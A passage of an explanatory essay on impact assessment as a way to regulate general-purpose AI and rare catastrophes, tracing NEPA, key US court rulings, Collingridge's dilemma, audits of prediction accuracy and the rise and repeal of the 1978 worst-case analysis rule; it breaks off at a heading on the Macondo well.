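# Impact assessment as a way to regulate general-purpose AI and rare catastrophes

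## What an impact assessment is and what it presupposes

An impact assessment is a written prediction of what a planned activity will do, with measures to reduce the bad effects. Whoever proposes the activity usually has to produce the assessment before an authority gives approval or work begins. A United States environmental statute of 1970 required federal agencies to produce impact assessments, and other countries then adopted the procedure for projects such as power stations and express roads. Lawmakers have since applied it to personal data and artificial intelligence (AI). In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski compared American and European laws, bills and guidance on AI and called the impact assessment their central tool.

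Impact assessment is also still spreading in environmental regulation, where it began. A treaty on marine life in the high seas, now in force, requires an assessment before a state authorises activities there. SPREP (2025), the environment agency of the Pacific island states, says these activities could include laying submarine cables and exploring for oil and gas. According to *From Entry into Force to Early Implementation* (2026), a brief on the treaty from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), such assessments are meant to inform decision-makers and to find ways of making the project less harmful.

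Both purposes carry assumptions about the kind of thing under assessment. Those assumptions are easier to see in a small road than in software.

### The steps, for a road through a wetland

The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) is the professional body for impact assessors. Its *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice* (January 1999) defines the process as identifying, predicting, evaluating and mitigating the effects of development proposals "prior to major decisions being taken and commitments made". IAIA divides the process into ten steps, and the high-seas treaty divides it into four stages in much the same order.

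Suppose a county wants to build a two-lane road across a wetland so that ambulances from a village can reach the hospital ten minutes sooner.

The first step is screening, in which an official decides whether the proposal needs an assessment and, if so, how detailed it should be. Resurfacing a car park would not need one, unlike the wetland road. The usual criteria are the project's size, location and possible effects. Harvard University's *Environmental Impact Assessment*, an online guide to the high-seas treaty, also lists how far the effects are "unknown or poorly understood", so under that treaty not knowing an activity's effects is a reason to examine it.

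Scoping then sets what the study will cover. For the road this might be the flow of water, the breeding of frogs, flooding on two neighbouring farms and noise in the village. This step has large consequences because nobody will later predict an effect that the scoping left out. The county also has to set out alternatives, such as a route around the wetland, a low bridge instead of an embankment, or no road and an ambulance station in the village.

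Prediction starts from a baseline, which Wang and Pan (2025) list as a separate stage in an article on marine science. The impact of the road is the difference between the wetland with the road and the wetland without it. If farm drains are already drying out the wetland, some of the frogs would disappear anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly blame the road for their loss. So an ecologist counts frogs over a breeding season, a hydrologist models how an embankment would hold back the water, and each estimates what the road would add.

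Mitigation follows an order of preference that practitioners call the mitigation hierarchy. The county should first avoid a harm (move the route), then reduce what it cannot avoid (put pipes under the embankment, build outside the breeding season), and offset only what is left (create new wetland elsewhere). IAIA's *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services in Impact Assessment* (2018) recommends applying the hierarchy rigorously. Some harm will still remain, and the assessor has to judge how important it is and whether it is acceptable, because no measurement can settle those questions.

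IAIA wants the people a project affects to have a say throughout the assessment, and wants the documents and the decision to address their concerns explicitly. Consultation has practical as well as democratic value. The farmers may know that the stream floods every tenth spring, which a one-year survey would probably miss.

The county then writes a report on its findings. In the United States, federal agencies must write the full version of this report, called an environmental impact statement, for major actions that significantly affect the environment. A reviewer checks whether the report covers the issues chosen during scoping and contains the information needed for a decision. After this review, someone approves the road, rejects it, or approves it with conditions.

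Follow-up begins after approval. Inspectors check that the county has laid the pipes it promised, and someone measures the water on both sides of the embankment for some years. IAIA's *Guidance for Implementing the IA Follow-Up Best Practices* (2024) treats follow-up as essential for projects to meet their commitments. How much an assessment relies on follow-up depends on its kind. Kaminski separates assessments that are a document finished before use begins from those that run as a continuing cycle of assessing, correcting and assessing again. With a finished document, the authority has a clear point at which it can refuse approval. Mistaken predictions are easier to deal with in a continuing cycle, but by the time a mistake is found, the road is open and the village depends on it.

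### A duty to assess and other kinds of rule

On its own, a duty to assess requires the county to find out and record the road's likely effects before deciding, but it doesn't limit what the county can decide. If the county predicts, honestly and in detail, that the road will destroy the wetland, and has considered the alternatives, it may still build the road. Many legal systems tie the assessment to a permit that an authority can refuse, but the power to refuse comes from the law on permits rather than from the duty to assess.

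Three other kinds of rule would treat the same road differently. A prescriptive rule specifies what the county must do, whatever its own study concludes. For example, it might require every road across a wetland to stand on piers. A performance standard sets a result and lets the county choose how to achieve it. It might allow the water levels on the two sides of the road to differ by no more than five centimetres. The county could meet that limit with piers, pipes or pumps, but someone would have to measure the levels. A prohibition forbids the road, either outright or until a stated condition is met, such as the county showing that no other route exists.

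These rules differ in who must know what, and when. To require piers, the lawmaker must already know that piers work, and must accept that in some shallow marsh they will be an expensive way to protect very little. A performance standard works only if inspectors can measure a quantity that tracks the harm closely enough. To ban roads through wetlands, the lawmaker must be confident that they are seldom worth the damage; where that is wrong, the village goes without its faster ambulance. The duty to assess requires the least knowledge from the lawmaker, who can leave the county to find out what matters at a particular site. That explains much of its appeal for new technologies, about which legislators know little.

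That convenience comes with a bias towards going ahead. Kaminski borrows the term "techno-correctionist" from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin for regulation that tries to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom addresses whether they should use it at all. She classes bans and licensing separately as precautionary measures, which presume that nobody should use a technology until someone has proved it safe enough. In practice the two kinds of regulation overlap. A regulator can make a licence depend on an assessment, a performance standard, or both. For the road, it could ban building in the breeding season, set a rule about water levels and require an assessment of everything else.

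### Five conditions

The road is an easy case. It meets five conditions without which the steps above do not work.

1. There is a defined activity. The county can draw the road on a map, with a length, a width and an opening date. Screening and scoping need such an object, because they ask what *this* project might do *here*.

2. Someone can predict the effects. Engineers have built a great many embankments and know roughly how water behaves around them. Laws tend to confine the duty to effects that are likely or "reasonably foreseeable", the usual legal test for what an assessment has to cover, and so they take for granted that the important effects will pass it.

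3. The assessor has the information. The county holds the drawings, can send people to the site, and knows its own plans better than any outsider does. This is the main argument for letting proposers assess their own projects. The argument against is that they want the answer to be yes, which is why IAIA asks for independent checks.

4. The decision can still change. An assessment that arrives when half the embankment is standing will not move it. IAIA wants the work to start as early as possible for this reason. The county must also control the outcome: if three other authorities would build the road anyway, its own restraint achieves little.

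5. People can put errors right. If the pipes turn out too narrow and one side of the wetland begins to dry, the county can dig them up and lay wider ones. This works only if the damage shows early, grows slowly and can be repaired.

The conditions support one another. Poor prediction matters much less where mistakes are easy to correct, and many ordinary assessments probably rely on this, combining rough forecasts with a good deal of later adjustment. The problem is more serious when prediction and correction both fail. The later sections examine whether all five conditions hold for general-purpose AI and for rare, very large harms.

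### General-purpose technologies

An impact assessment presupposes a defined activity, which is hard to specify for a technology that people can use for almost anything. Economists call the broadest of these "general purpose technologies". In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (working paper 1992, journal article 1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that a few such technologies seem to drive whole eras of growth. Their examples were the steam engine and the electric motor in the past, and semiconductors and computers in their own time.

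Bresnahan and Trajtenberg define a general-purpose technology by three features. It is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it as an input. It has room for technical improvement, which Jovanovic and Rousseau, in comparing the eras of electricity and information technology, describe as getting better over time and so becoming cheaper for its users. It also has "innovational complementarities", which means that advances in the technology make research and development more productive in the industries that use it. For example, a better motor cuts the cost of running existing machines and also prompts people to design new ones.

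Each feature makes an assessor's job harder. If an official in the 1770s had asked James Watt for an impact assessment of his steam engine, Watt could have described pumping water out of mines, which was what his customers wanted. He could hardly have described railways, since these depended on later improvements to the engine and on other people's inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg observed that the makers and users of a general-purpose technology have difficulty forecasting each other's technical developments. They were worried about slow innovation, not harm, but anyone who has to predict the technology's effects faces the same difficulty.

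The concept of a general-purpose AI model is narrower. It refers to a single model that can perform many distinct tasks and that companies other than its developer build into products. Whether AI as a whole counts as a general-purpose technology depends on how widely it spreads and how it affects the economy. A lawmaker deciding what a developer should assess before releasing a model needs only the narrower concept.

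### Four properties of risk that people confuse

The conditions about prediction and correction can fail in several ways, which discussions of catastrophe often conflate under words such as "extreme" or "tail risk". Four properties need to be distinguished.

Low probability means only that an event seldom happens. A fire is unlikely to destroy a particular family's house in a given year, but insurers have records of so many houses that they can price the risk with some confidence. The loss also has an upper limit, because a house can burn down only once. The main problem with assessing rare events of this kind is that busy assessors leave them out.

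A pattern of losses has a fat tail when extreme events are common enough to dominate the average. Repair bills on an old house can follow this pattern. In most years the owner pays for a tap or a few roof tiles, and then one year the foundations give way and cost more than all the other repairs together. An owner who budgets from five ordinary years will set aside far too little, even with complete records. Heights do not have a fat tail, because no single very tall person can shift a town's average much. When losses have a fat tail, an uneventful record is weak evidence that the future will be mild, yet assessors mostly have to rely on past records.

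Deep uncertainty is the state in which nobody can defend any probability for an outcome. Parents are in this position when they choose a school for a five-year-old with an eye to the jobs of forty years from now. They can list possibilities, but they have no basis for giving any of them a figure such as 12 per cent. Kaminski traces the distinction between this kind of uncertainty and measurable risk to the economists Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 of "unmeasurable uncertainty", and John Maynard Keynes, who in 1937 described matters with "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Formal risk analysis ordinarily multiplies the likelihood of an event by the size of the loss, which cannot be done without a defensible likelihood.

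A change is irreversible if no later effort can restore what was lost. Felling a two-hundred-year-old oak in a garden is irreversible, even though the result is neither improbable nor uncertain. Irreversibility removes the owner's chance to learn from the mistake, because if monitoring later shows that the garden was better with the tree, the finding can only help other owners decide whether to fell theirs.

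These properties can occur singly or together. The wetland road has all of them to a small degree. A tanker crash that spills solvent into the water is improbable, and the cost of such spills may well have a fat tail. Nobody knows what the wetland's plants might have been worth to future science, and if the road wipes out a frog that lives nowhere else, the loss is permanent. The properties call for different remedies. Better statistics help with rare events that have a long record, but not with irreversible losses, which have to be prevented in advance. Under deep uncertainty, more calculation may even do harm if it produces a precise number that a decision-maker then believes.

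## The first impact assessments, 1970 to 1980

### The National Environmental Policy Act

An American statute, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), introduced impact assessment when it took effect on 1 January 1970. It mainly targeted the federal government. *Environmental Impact Assessment: Challenges and Opportunities* (1995), by Leonard Ortolano and Anne Shepherd, recounts that the agencies in charge of dams, highways and power facilities had missions that did not force them to account for environmental damage. NEPA made every federal agency consider such damage. The act's main sponsor in the Senate called its procedural duties "action-forcing". He said that without them the act's lofty declarations of policy would be only declarations, and the judges in the Calvert Cliffs case later quoted the passage.

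The duty to write an environmental impact statement applies to proposals for legislation and to "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Courts soon read "action" broadly, to include a dam an agency builds, a licence for a private power station, a lease of federal land or federal money for a state highway. A county that builds a road through a wetland would therefore come under NEPA only if it needed a federal permit or federal funds. Kenta Tsuda, in *Administrative Bulkheads* (2021), describes two thresholds that determine how much work the agency must do. The agency can leave out any effect that is not reasonably foreseeable, and it must write the full statement only if some foreseeable effect may be significant.

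The original text listed five subjects for the statement: the environmental impact of the action, its unavoidable adverse effects, the alternatives, the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. In 2023 Congress added the words "reasonably foreseeable" to the list, a limit that courts had long applied.

This scheme depends mainly on comparing alternatives. A statement that describes only one highway route shows that the highway will do some damage, which everybody already knew. Adding a second route and the option of building nothing lets readers see how much of the damage the agency could avoid and what it would have to give up to do so.

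After screening and scoping, the agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, and issues a final version before it decides. Citizens who think it has skipped a step can sue, and in the 1970s they often did.

### Strict courts and a procedural statute

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, lost an early and important suit. According to *Calvert Cliffs*, a contemporary account by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, the commission had evaluated only the radiological effects of nuclear plants until shortly before the case. Its new rules under NEPA required little more. A licensing board could ignore environmental questions that no party had raised and treat a question as settled if another agency regulated it.

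The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected these rules in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The judges wrote that the commission had to raise environmental questions itself at every important stage, rather than sit back "like an umpire" and wait for others to bring arguments. They also held that NEPA required the commission to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental costs, so it could not rely on another agency's general standards. After the ruling, all federal agencies knew that a judge might check each step of their procedure.

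In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court settled the open question of what judges could demand beyond the required procedure. The D.C. Circuit had sent back decisions to license two nuclear plants, partly because it thought regulators had not examined radioactive waste thoroughly enough. The Supreme Court reversed it unanimously. Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) records the justices' complaint of "judicial intervention run riot". They held that judges may not invent procedures beyond those in the statutes, and that the duties NEPA places on agencies are "essentially procedural". They also held that agencies need to study only feasible alternatives, not every idea an opponent mentions.

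As Tsuda puts it, an agency that has examined and disclosed the available information is therefore free under NEPA to run a risk of any size. The later history of the waste rule is an example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's licensing work, told its licensing boards to assume that a future permanent repository would release no radioactivity. It admitted that this was uncertain, and in 1983 the Supreme Court let the assumption stand. The United States still has no permanent repository for waste from its power stations. In 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah, the court again called NEPA purely procedural and told judges to defer to agencies on how far the analysis in an impact statement must extend.

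A procedural duty can still stop a project, because disclosure gives opponents something to organise around. Ortolano and Shepherd describe a proposed dam on the Liwu River in Taiwan whose assessors gave the loss of a treasured landscape a numerical score, which opponents ridiculed. After a second, independent assessment and a review of the dam's economics, the project stopped and the area became a national park. Such outcomes seem to be the exception. In the case studies they reviewed, assessments usually led to measures to reduce the damage but did not change the project's type, size or location. Ortolano and Shepherd attribute this to timing, since many assessments began after the important decisions had been made, and some after construction had started.

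### The breeder-reactor case

If assessments of single projects come too late, one remedy is to assess the whole programme behind them. In 1971, a group of scientists asked a court to order such an assessment for a technology that did not yet exist commercially.

The technology was the liquid-metal fast breeder reactor. Ordinary reactors depend mainly on uranium-235, which is scarce. A breeder surrounds its core with the much more common uranium-238, and fast neutrons turn some of it into plutonium-239, which is also a fuel. The AEC expected a typical breeder to produce enough plutonium in about ten years to refuel itself and fuel another reactor of similar size. It had published a ten-volume plan in 1968, and in June 1971 President Nixon committed the country to a successful demonstration by 1980. The commission's forecasters expected utilities to build 49 breeders in the 1980s, 453 in the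 1990s and 733 in the 2000s.

The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, which collected and circulated information on social questions in science, had sued the Atomic Energy Commission that May. It asked only for an impact statement on the development programme, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1971). The commission was willing to write statements for individual plants but thought one for the programme was premature. The federal district court in Washington (1972) agreed that a statement could wait for a demonstration plant. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973).

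Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had also written the Calvert Cliffs opinion, first considered whether research could count as a federal action. He reasoned that an agency developing a new reactor makes it possible for someone else to affect the environment, just as an agency licensing a plant does, because no utility can build the reactor until the technology works. Once the government has spent billions on making new technologies commercially feasible, he added, "the investment in their development acts to compel their application". That money can't be recovered, so the remaining cost of using the technology looks small, and the balance of costs and benefits in a study written at that point would already favor using it.

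Wright thought the hardest question in the case was when the statement had to be written. The district judge had remarked that nobody needs an impact statement at the stage of E = mc², but that one must surely exist long before a thousand breeder reactors stand around the country. A statement written too early would be guesswork, but waiting until it could be accurate might make it too late to be useful. Wright proposed weighing four factors and found that each favored writing a statement immediately.

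1. How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon? Congress was paying heavily, the president had set a date, and the commission itself professed confidence.
2. How much meaningful information exists about the effects of the technology and of its alternatives? The commission had already estimated the yearly waste of one plant and the number of plants, so it could work out the total.
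3. How far is the programme committing resources irretrievably and closing off options? The government was spending more than $100 million a year, and the commission admitted that this slowed the development of other technologies.
4. How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds? The commission expected 600,000 cubic feet of concentrated high-level radioactive waste by the year 2000, dangerous for hundreds of years.

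The commission had argued that it could not predict the breeder's environmental effects. The court rejected this because the commission had already given Congress a cost-benefit analysis of the breeder that ran past the year 2000 and left out the environmental costs. If the commission could use such forecasts to seek funding, it could also use them in an impact statement. Wright wrote that NEPA requires "reasonable forecasting" but not prophecy, and that an impact statement should admit where an effect is unknown. Before a federal rule on worst cases arrived in 1978, judges never clearly explained how far an agency had to explore such unknowns, according to *The NEPA Worst Case Analysis Regulation* (Rosenbaum, 1984).

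Two further parts of the ruling matter for technologies that have not yet harmed anybody. The Scientists' Institute could not show that the programme had polluted anything, but the court let it sue because, without an impact statement, it lacked information that it existed to spread. The court also held that an agency that thinks a programme too young for assessment must give its reasons and reconsider regularly, perhaps every year. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) described the case as shifting attention from single projects to the earliest phases of policy. However, the judges did not question whether the breeder programme was wise, and nobody had asked them to halt it.

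Courts could impose the four factors as a test only briefly. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a dispute over coal mining on the Great Plains, the Supreme Court held that judges have no authority to decide when a statement is due by balancing factors of their own. The duty to prepare one arises when an agency makes a proposal. Agencies still write statements for whole programmes, but the ruling made it much harder to force an agency to write one before it has formally proposed anything.

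The breeder forecasts proved wrong. President Carter postponed commercial breeders in 1977, largely because he feared that plutonium would spread nuclear weapons, and in 1983 Congress stopped paying for the demonstration plant, whose costs had grown several times over. American utilities built none of the 1,235 reactors. The estimate of waste per plant may well have been sound, but the commission got the number of plants wrong, and any estimate of total waste depended on that number. This suggests that Wright's second factor was less favourable than he thought, because engineers could predict what one breeder would do much better than anyone could predict whether the country would want breeders. His order still had a purpose, since a statement in 1973 could still have helped Congress choose between energy technologies.

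### Collingridge's dilemma

Wright treated the conflict between early and late assessment as a question of finding the right moment. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that a right moment existed. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but cannot yet see the harms that would give them a reason to. By the time those harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as Collingridge's dilemma.

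One of his examples was the motor car. A British royal commission that studied the car in its early years thought its most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. This was a reasonable judgment, because dust was the harm the commissioners could observe, and nothing on the roads at the time suggested that there would be suburbs where nobody could live without a car. Once those suburbs existed, a government that wanted fewer cars had to deal with the location of houses, shops and jobs, and with every industry that depended on the car.

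An impact assessment is an attempt to solve the first half of the dilemma through better foresight. Collingridge thought this would seldom succeed and concentrated on the second half. In his view, decision-makers should assume that they will be wrong and prefer technologies in which they can discover errors quickly and correct them cheaply. That favours small units, short construction times and keeping rival technologies alive even when one looks best. By these standards the breeder was a poor choice whatever its impact statement might have contained, because each plant would be huge, take years to build and tie up money that could have kept the alternatives going.

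There may be a middle period when people have some knowledge of a technology's effects and some control over it, which would weaken the dilemma. The breeder programme seems to have had one. It ran for decades under a single government sponsor, with published plans, and two branches of that government eventually stopped it. A technology that spreads within a few years, through many private firms, would leave a much shorter period of that kind. Collingridge's own remedy works for errors that people can correct, but gives little help where the first clear evidence of a harm is the irreversible harm itself.

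### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress tried another way of looking ahead by setting up the Office of Technology Assessment, a small research body that worked for Congress until a new majority cut off its funding in 1995. Unlike an agency studying its own project under NEPA, the office had no stake in the answer. Committees of Congress asked for studies, and a board of senators and representatives, split equally by chamber and party, decided which ones to start. The studies usually covered a technology or a policy question rather than a project with a site and a construction date. Staff worked with panels of outside experts and interested groups, and their reports generally set out several options without recommending one.

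The office could study a technology even if nobody had proposed a project. But it lacked what made NEPA effective, because no decision had to wait for its reports and nobody could sue over a bad one. Its influence depended on whether legislators chose to read the reports, and it had no power to prevent its own closure.

### How the predictions turned out

Both schemes assume that experts can predict effects. Researchers can check this for environmental statements by comparing the predictions in an old statement with the effects of the finished project, but few have done so. *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a research proposal from AASHTO, the association of American state transport officials, noted that there was little or no information on how accurate NEPA predictions had been.

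Paul Culhane's 1987 audit covered 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 American impact statements. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, and unanticipated impacts were even rarer. But only 30 per cent of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was so vague. A forecast that a highway will bring "some increase in noise", for example, would be accurate whether the increase was small or large. According to Ortolano and Shepherd, specialists often relied on professional judgment, and when they used mathematical models they seldom explained the assumptions.

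Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, assessed only predictions that were quantified and testable. He reviewed 181 statements, according to *Who's Assessing the Assessments* in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer. The predictions' average accuracy was 44 per cent, with a standard error of 5 points. This score measures how close the predicted numbers came to the actual ones, not the share of predictions that came true. The most worrying result is that accuracy averaged 33 per cent where the impact turned out worse than predicted, compared with 53 per cent where it was no worse.

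In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) followed up 865 predictions from 28 British projects. They could check 56 per cent of them, and 79 per cent of those were accurate or nearly so. Fewer than half of all the predictions were therefore both checkable and roughly right. The 79 per cent figure is consistent with Buckley's lower one, because "nearly accurate" is a looser standard than a score for numerical closeness.

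The audits largely agree that assessors are best at naming the kinds of effect a familiar project will have on its surroundings. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, also finds that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often overestimate or underestimate its size. At the Olympic Dam mine in South Australia, ten years of monitoring showed that the original statement had confirmed or predicted over 95 per cent of the bird, reptile and amphibian species on the site, though it did less well on mammals, according to *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component*. Assessors can compile a species list from earlier surveys and the known habits of animals, but it is harder to predict how far a population will shrink once the mine opens.

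None of these samples could reveal much about rare accidents. Suppose that each of the 28 British projects carried a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster that its statement had overlooked. Over ten years, an auditor would have about a 97 per cent chance of seeing no disaster at any of them, and in that case would have no reason to rate the statements lower.

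## Worst-case analysis and its repeal, 1978 to 2010

Assessors probably won't consider disasters too rare for an audit to catch unless a rule makes them. American agencies had such a rule from 1979 to 1986. It required a worst-case analysis, which describes a project's worst plausible outcome even when nobody knows how probable it is.

The rule came from the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office that NEPA created to oversee how agencies apply the act. After complaints about paperwork and delay, President Carter ordered the Council in 1977 to write regulations that would bind every federal agency. It issued them in November 1978.

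### The 1978 rule

The worst-case duty was part of a section on "incomplete or unavailable information". The Federal Register (1986), the government's official journal, reprinted the original text when the Council amended it. If an agency writing a full environmental impact statement found a gap in its knowledge of a significant harm, the section required it to do up to four things.

1. It had to disclose that the information was missing or uncertain.
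2. If the information was essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives, and the cost of getting it was not "exorbitant", the agency had to get it and put it in the statement.
3. If the cost was exorbitant, or if the information was important and nobody knew how to obtain it, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If it then went ahead, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable or improbable the worst case was.

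In 1981 the Council gave the example of a power station that would draw cooling water from a river and kill an unknown number of young fish. The agency would have to disclose and consider the possibility that the whole commercial or sport fishery would be lost. The Council also wanted statements to describe a range of milder and more likely outcomes, so that readers would not see only the catastrophe.

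The order of the steps gave agencies a reason to do research. Before 1978, an agency that knew little about a harm could write little about it. Under the new rule, an agency that chose not to count the fish in a fishery, for example, had to write about the fishery's collapse, so it might well prefer to do the count.

The rule also kept the size of a possible loss separate from its likelihood, whereas ordinary risk analysis combines the two into one figure. Courts disagreed about whether agencies had to keep them separate. *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs* (McChesney, 1983) describes a dispute over lorries carrying spent nuclear fuel, in which a judge faulted the Department of Transportation for considering only a single figure for overall risk. That figure combined frequent small accidents with rare, very large ones. An appeal court overturned the decision later in 1983 and let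 the department use the single figure.

### Supertankers in Galveston Bay

An appeal court first interpreted the worst-case rule in a case about a proposed oil terminal inside Galveston Bay, Texas. Galveston's port utility and a private company wanted to build the terminal and deepen the channels so that supertankers of up to 320,000 deadweight tons could reach it. Tankers averaging 50,000 tons already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the bay. The bay was also the state's largest estuary, and 98 per cent of Texas's commercial fishing industry depended on fish that spent part of their lives there.

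The Army Corps of Engineers wrote an impact statement and issued the permits in 1980. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued because the statement did not describe what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay.

The Corps had estimated the probability of an oil spill, modelled how the oil would spread and discussed the damage. It expected no increase in the chance of a major spill, partly because fewer ships would carry the same amount of oil. Its model followed an average spill for only 24 hours, yet the Corps concluded from it that "any spill" would have a minor effect on the bay as a whole. The trial judge noticed that the model could not support this conclusion, but he upheld the impact statement because he thought a worst-case analysis would be guesswork.

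In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Fifth Circuit reversed the district judge. All parties agreed that a total loss of the oil cargo could happen, that it could be catastrophic, and that no existing method could predict the oil's movements beyond the first day. Those movements were therefore important information that nobody knew how to obtain, so the rule required a worst-case analysis.

The Corps objected that the accident was too remote to need a worst-case analysis. The court replied that an agency could not leave out a worst case just because it was improbable. The agency had to describe the accident, indicate how improbable it was, and then give it whatever weight it deserved in the decision.

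On guesswork, the Fifth Circuit held that an analysis that goes beyond existing methods cannot meet the standard of proof that applies to the rest of an impact statement, but it must project from known facts. In this case, the tides and currents of the bay were a sufficient basis. The Corps could still issue the permits once it had rewritten the statement.

This is a workable way to treat deep uncertainty. The ruling required only an honest account of what would be in the water after an accident and where the currents would take it. Nobody had to invent a probability for the accident, but the account was required even without one.

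The port seems never to have needed the new analysis. In her master's thesis on the dispute, *Analysis of a Worst Case Oil Spill Requirement for a Galveston, Texas*, Meisner (1986) reported that changes in oil imports and prices had delayed the project until it probably no longer made economic sense. She concluded that including the worst case in the first statement would have been better both economically and environmentally.

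### The argument over the rule

The court did not have to decide how bad a worst case must be, because the loss of a full cargo was an obvious stopping point. McChesney asked whether the Corps should also have considered two supertankers colliding in a storm while migratory birds were breeding. For a nuclear plant, the worst case could be a meltdown at night, or on a summer Saturday with the wind blowing towards a crowded beach. She also pointed out that the rule gave a project's opponents an official "horror story" to take to the public. Agencies disliked this, and their impact statements rarely addressed the rule.

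In August 1983 the Council proposed guidance that would have required a worst-case analysis only for harms above an initial threshold of probability. One reply came from Nicholas Yost, the Council's general counsel from 1977 to 1981, who had led the drafting of the regulations. In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, Yost (1983) argued that such a threshold would remove the cases for which he and his colleagues had written the rule, which were improbable but conceivable catastrophes. Nobody would build a nuclear plant with a 60 per cent chance of melting down within ten years, he argued, and nobody would need a special analysis to decide. He wrote that people keep nuclear plants out of city centres, despite the plants' good safety record, because of what could happen there.

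He also thought the word "remote" had confused the discussion. Noise on an uninhabited island is a remote concern because it bothers nobody, so an agency can reasonably skip it. A reactor accident is remote only in that it is unlikely. Nuclear regulators had long treated the most severe class of accident as too unlikely to consider, until one occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Yost calculated that fewer than 500 federal actions a year needed an impact statement and that the rule affected only a small proportion of those. In four years it had featured in fewer than five published court decisions. These figures show that the rule put little burden on agencies, but that may be because agencies mostly ignored it.

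The Council withdrew its guidance in 1984 and asked the public whether it should change the rule itself. Most of the 161 responses reported problems with worst-case analysis. A footnote to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) records some of the criticism. One complaint was that anybody could produce a worse "worst case" by adding another variable to the scenario. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, told the Council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis", because the rule had no connection with the disciplines that deal with uncertainty. The Council came to believe that lawsuits were forcing agencies to spend time on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful.

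The complaint about adding variables is serious, but its force depends on the activity. A ship can spill no more than it carries, and an engineer can calculate the most oil that an uncontrolled well could release in a day. In such cases the analyst can stop at the physical limit. When an activity has no known physical limit, somebody has to choose where to stop, and opponents can always call the choice arbitrary.

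### The 1986 amendment

The Council published its amendment in April 1986. It kept the first two steps, so agencies still had to disclose gaps and fill them where the cost was not exorbitant. Where they could not fill a gap, the statement now had to include four items:

1. a statement that the information is incomplete or unavailable;
2. an explanation of why it matters for evaluating reasonably foreseeable, significant harms;
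3. a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence;
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harms, using approaches or methods "generally accepted in the scientific community".

Under a further sentence, a harm with catastrophic consequences counted as reasonably foreseeable even if its probability was low, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, did not rest on "pure conjecture", and stayed within the "rule of reason". Judges used "rule of reason" to mean that a statement need not examine remote and highly speculative effects.

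According to the Federal Register, the Council wanted to keep the old rule's goals but thought worst-case analysis was a poor way to reach them and could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". It denied that the change would weaken environmental protection and described the new approach as less sensational and more professional. It declined to prescribe a particular method, such as formal risk assessment, because methods go out of date. It also told agencies to report responsible opposing views instead of choosing the one theory that suited them.

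Under the amendment, agencies no longer had to weigh the need for a project against its risks while writing the impact statement, because the Council thought this belonged at the end of the process. They also no longer had to indicate how likely a harm was, although the Council encouraged them to do so where the figures were reliable.

Yost's objection applies only partly to the final rule. He had attacked a threshold of probability, and the rule expressly included improbable catastrophes. But it changed the standard of evidence. The Fifth Circuit had told the Corps to project beyond what accepted methods could show, whereas the new rule called for an evaluation based on accepted methods. The loss of a supertanker's cargo would still have qualified, because other large tankers had already been wrecked. Where no accepted method can assess a harm, however, an agency can do little more than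 report the gap and summarise the available evidence. The rule is therefore weakest for new technologies, which have the shortest records and the least settled methods.

### The ski resort case

The Supreme Court considered the repeal in a case that involved a proposed ski resort and no catastrophe. A company wanted to build on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in Washington State, and the largest version of the resort would have had 16 lifts and held 10,500 skiers at a time. The Forest Service wrote an impact statement and decided to issue a permit. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, thought the statement lacked a sound estimate of the effect on a herd of mule deer and ordered a worst-case analysis. The judges knew that the Council had repealed the rule, but they believed the rule had only codified what earlier court decisions required.

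In May 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It found that earlier decisions had required agencies to describe environmental effects even when those effects were uncertain, but had never required a worst-case analysis. The Council's old rule may have been a permissible reading of NEPA, but the act did not require it. The Court deferred to the new rule because the Council had good reasons for the change. It also said that NEPA is purely procedural, so the Forest Service could have approved the resort after proper study even if it expected to lose the whole deer herd.

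The ruling meant that the duty to describe a worst case had rested entirely on a regulation, which the Council was free to create or abolish. By the same reasoning, a future Council could abolish the 1986 replacement.

### The reviews behind the Macondo well

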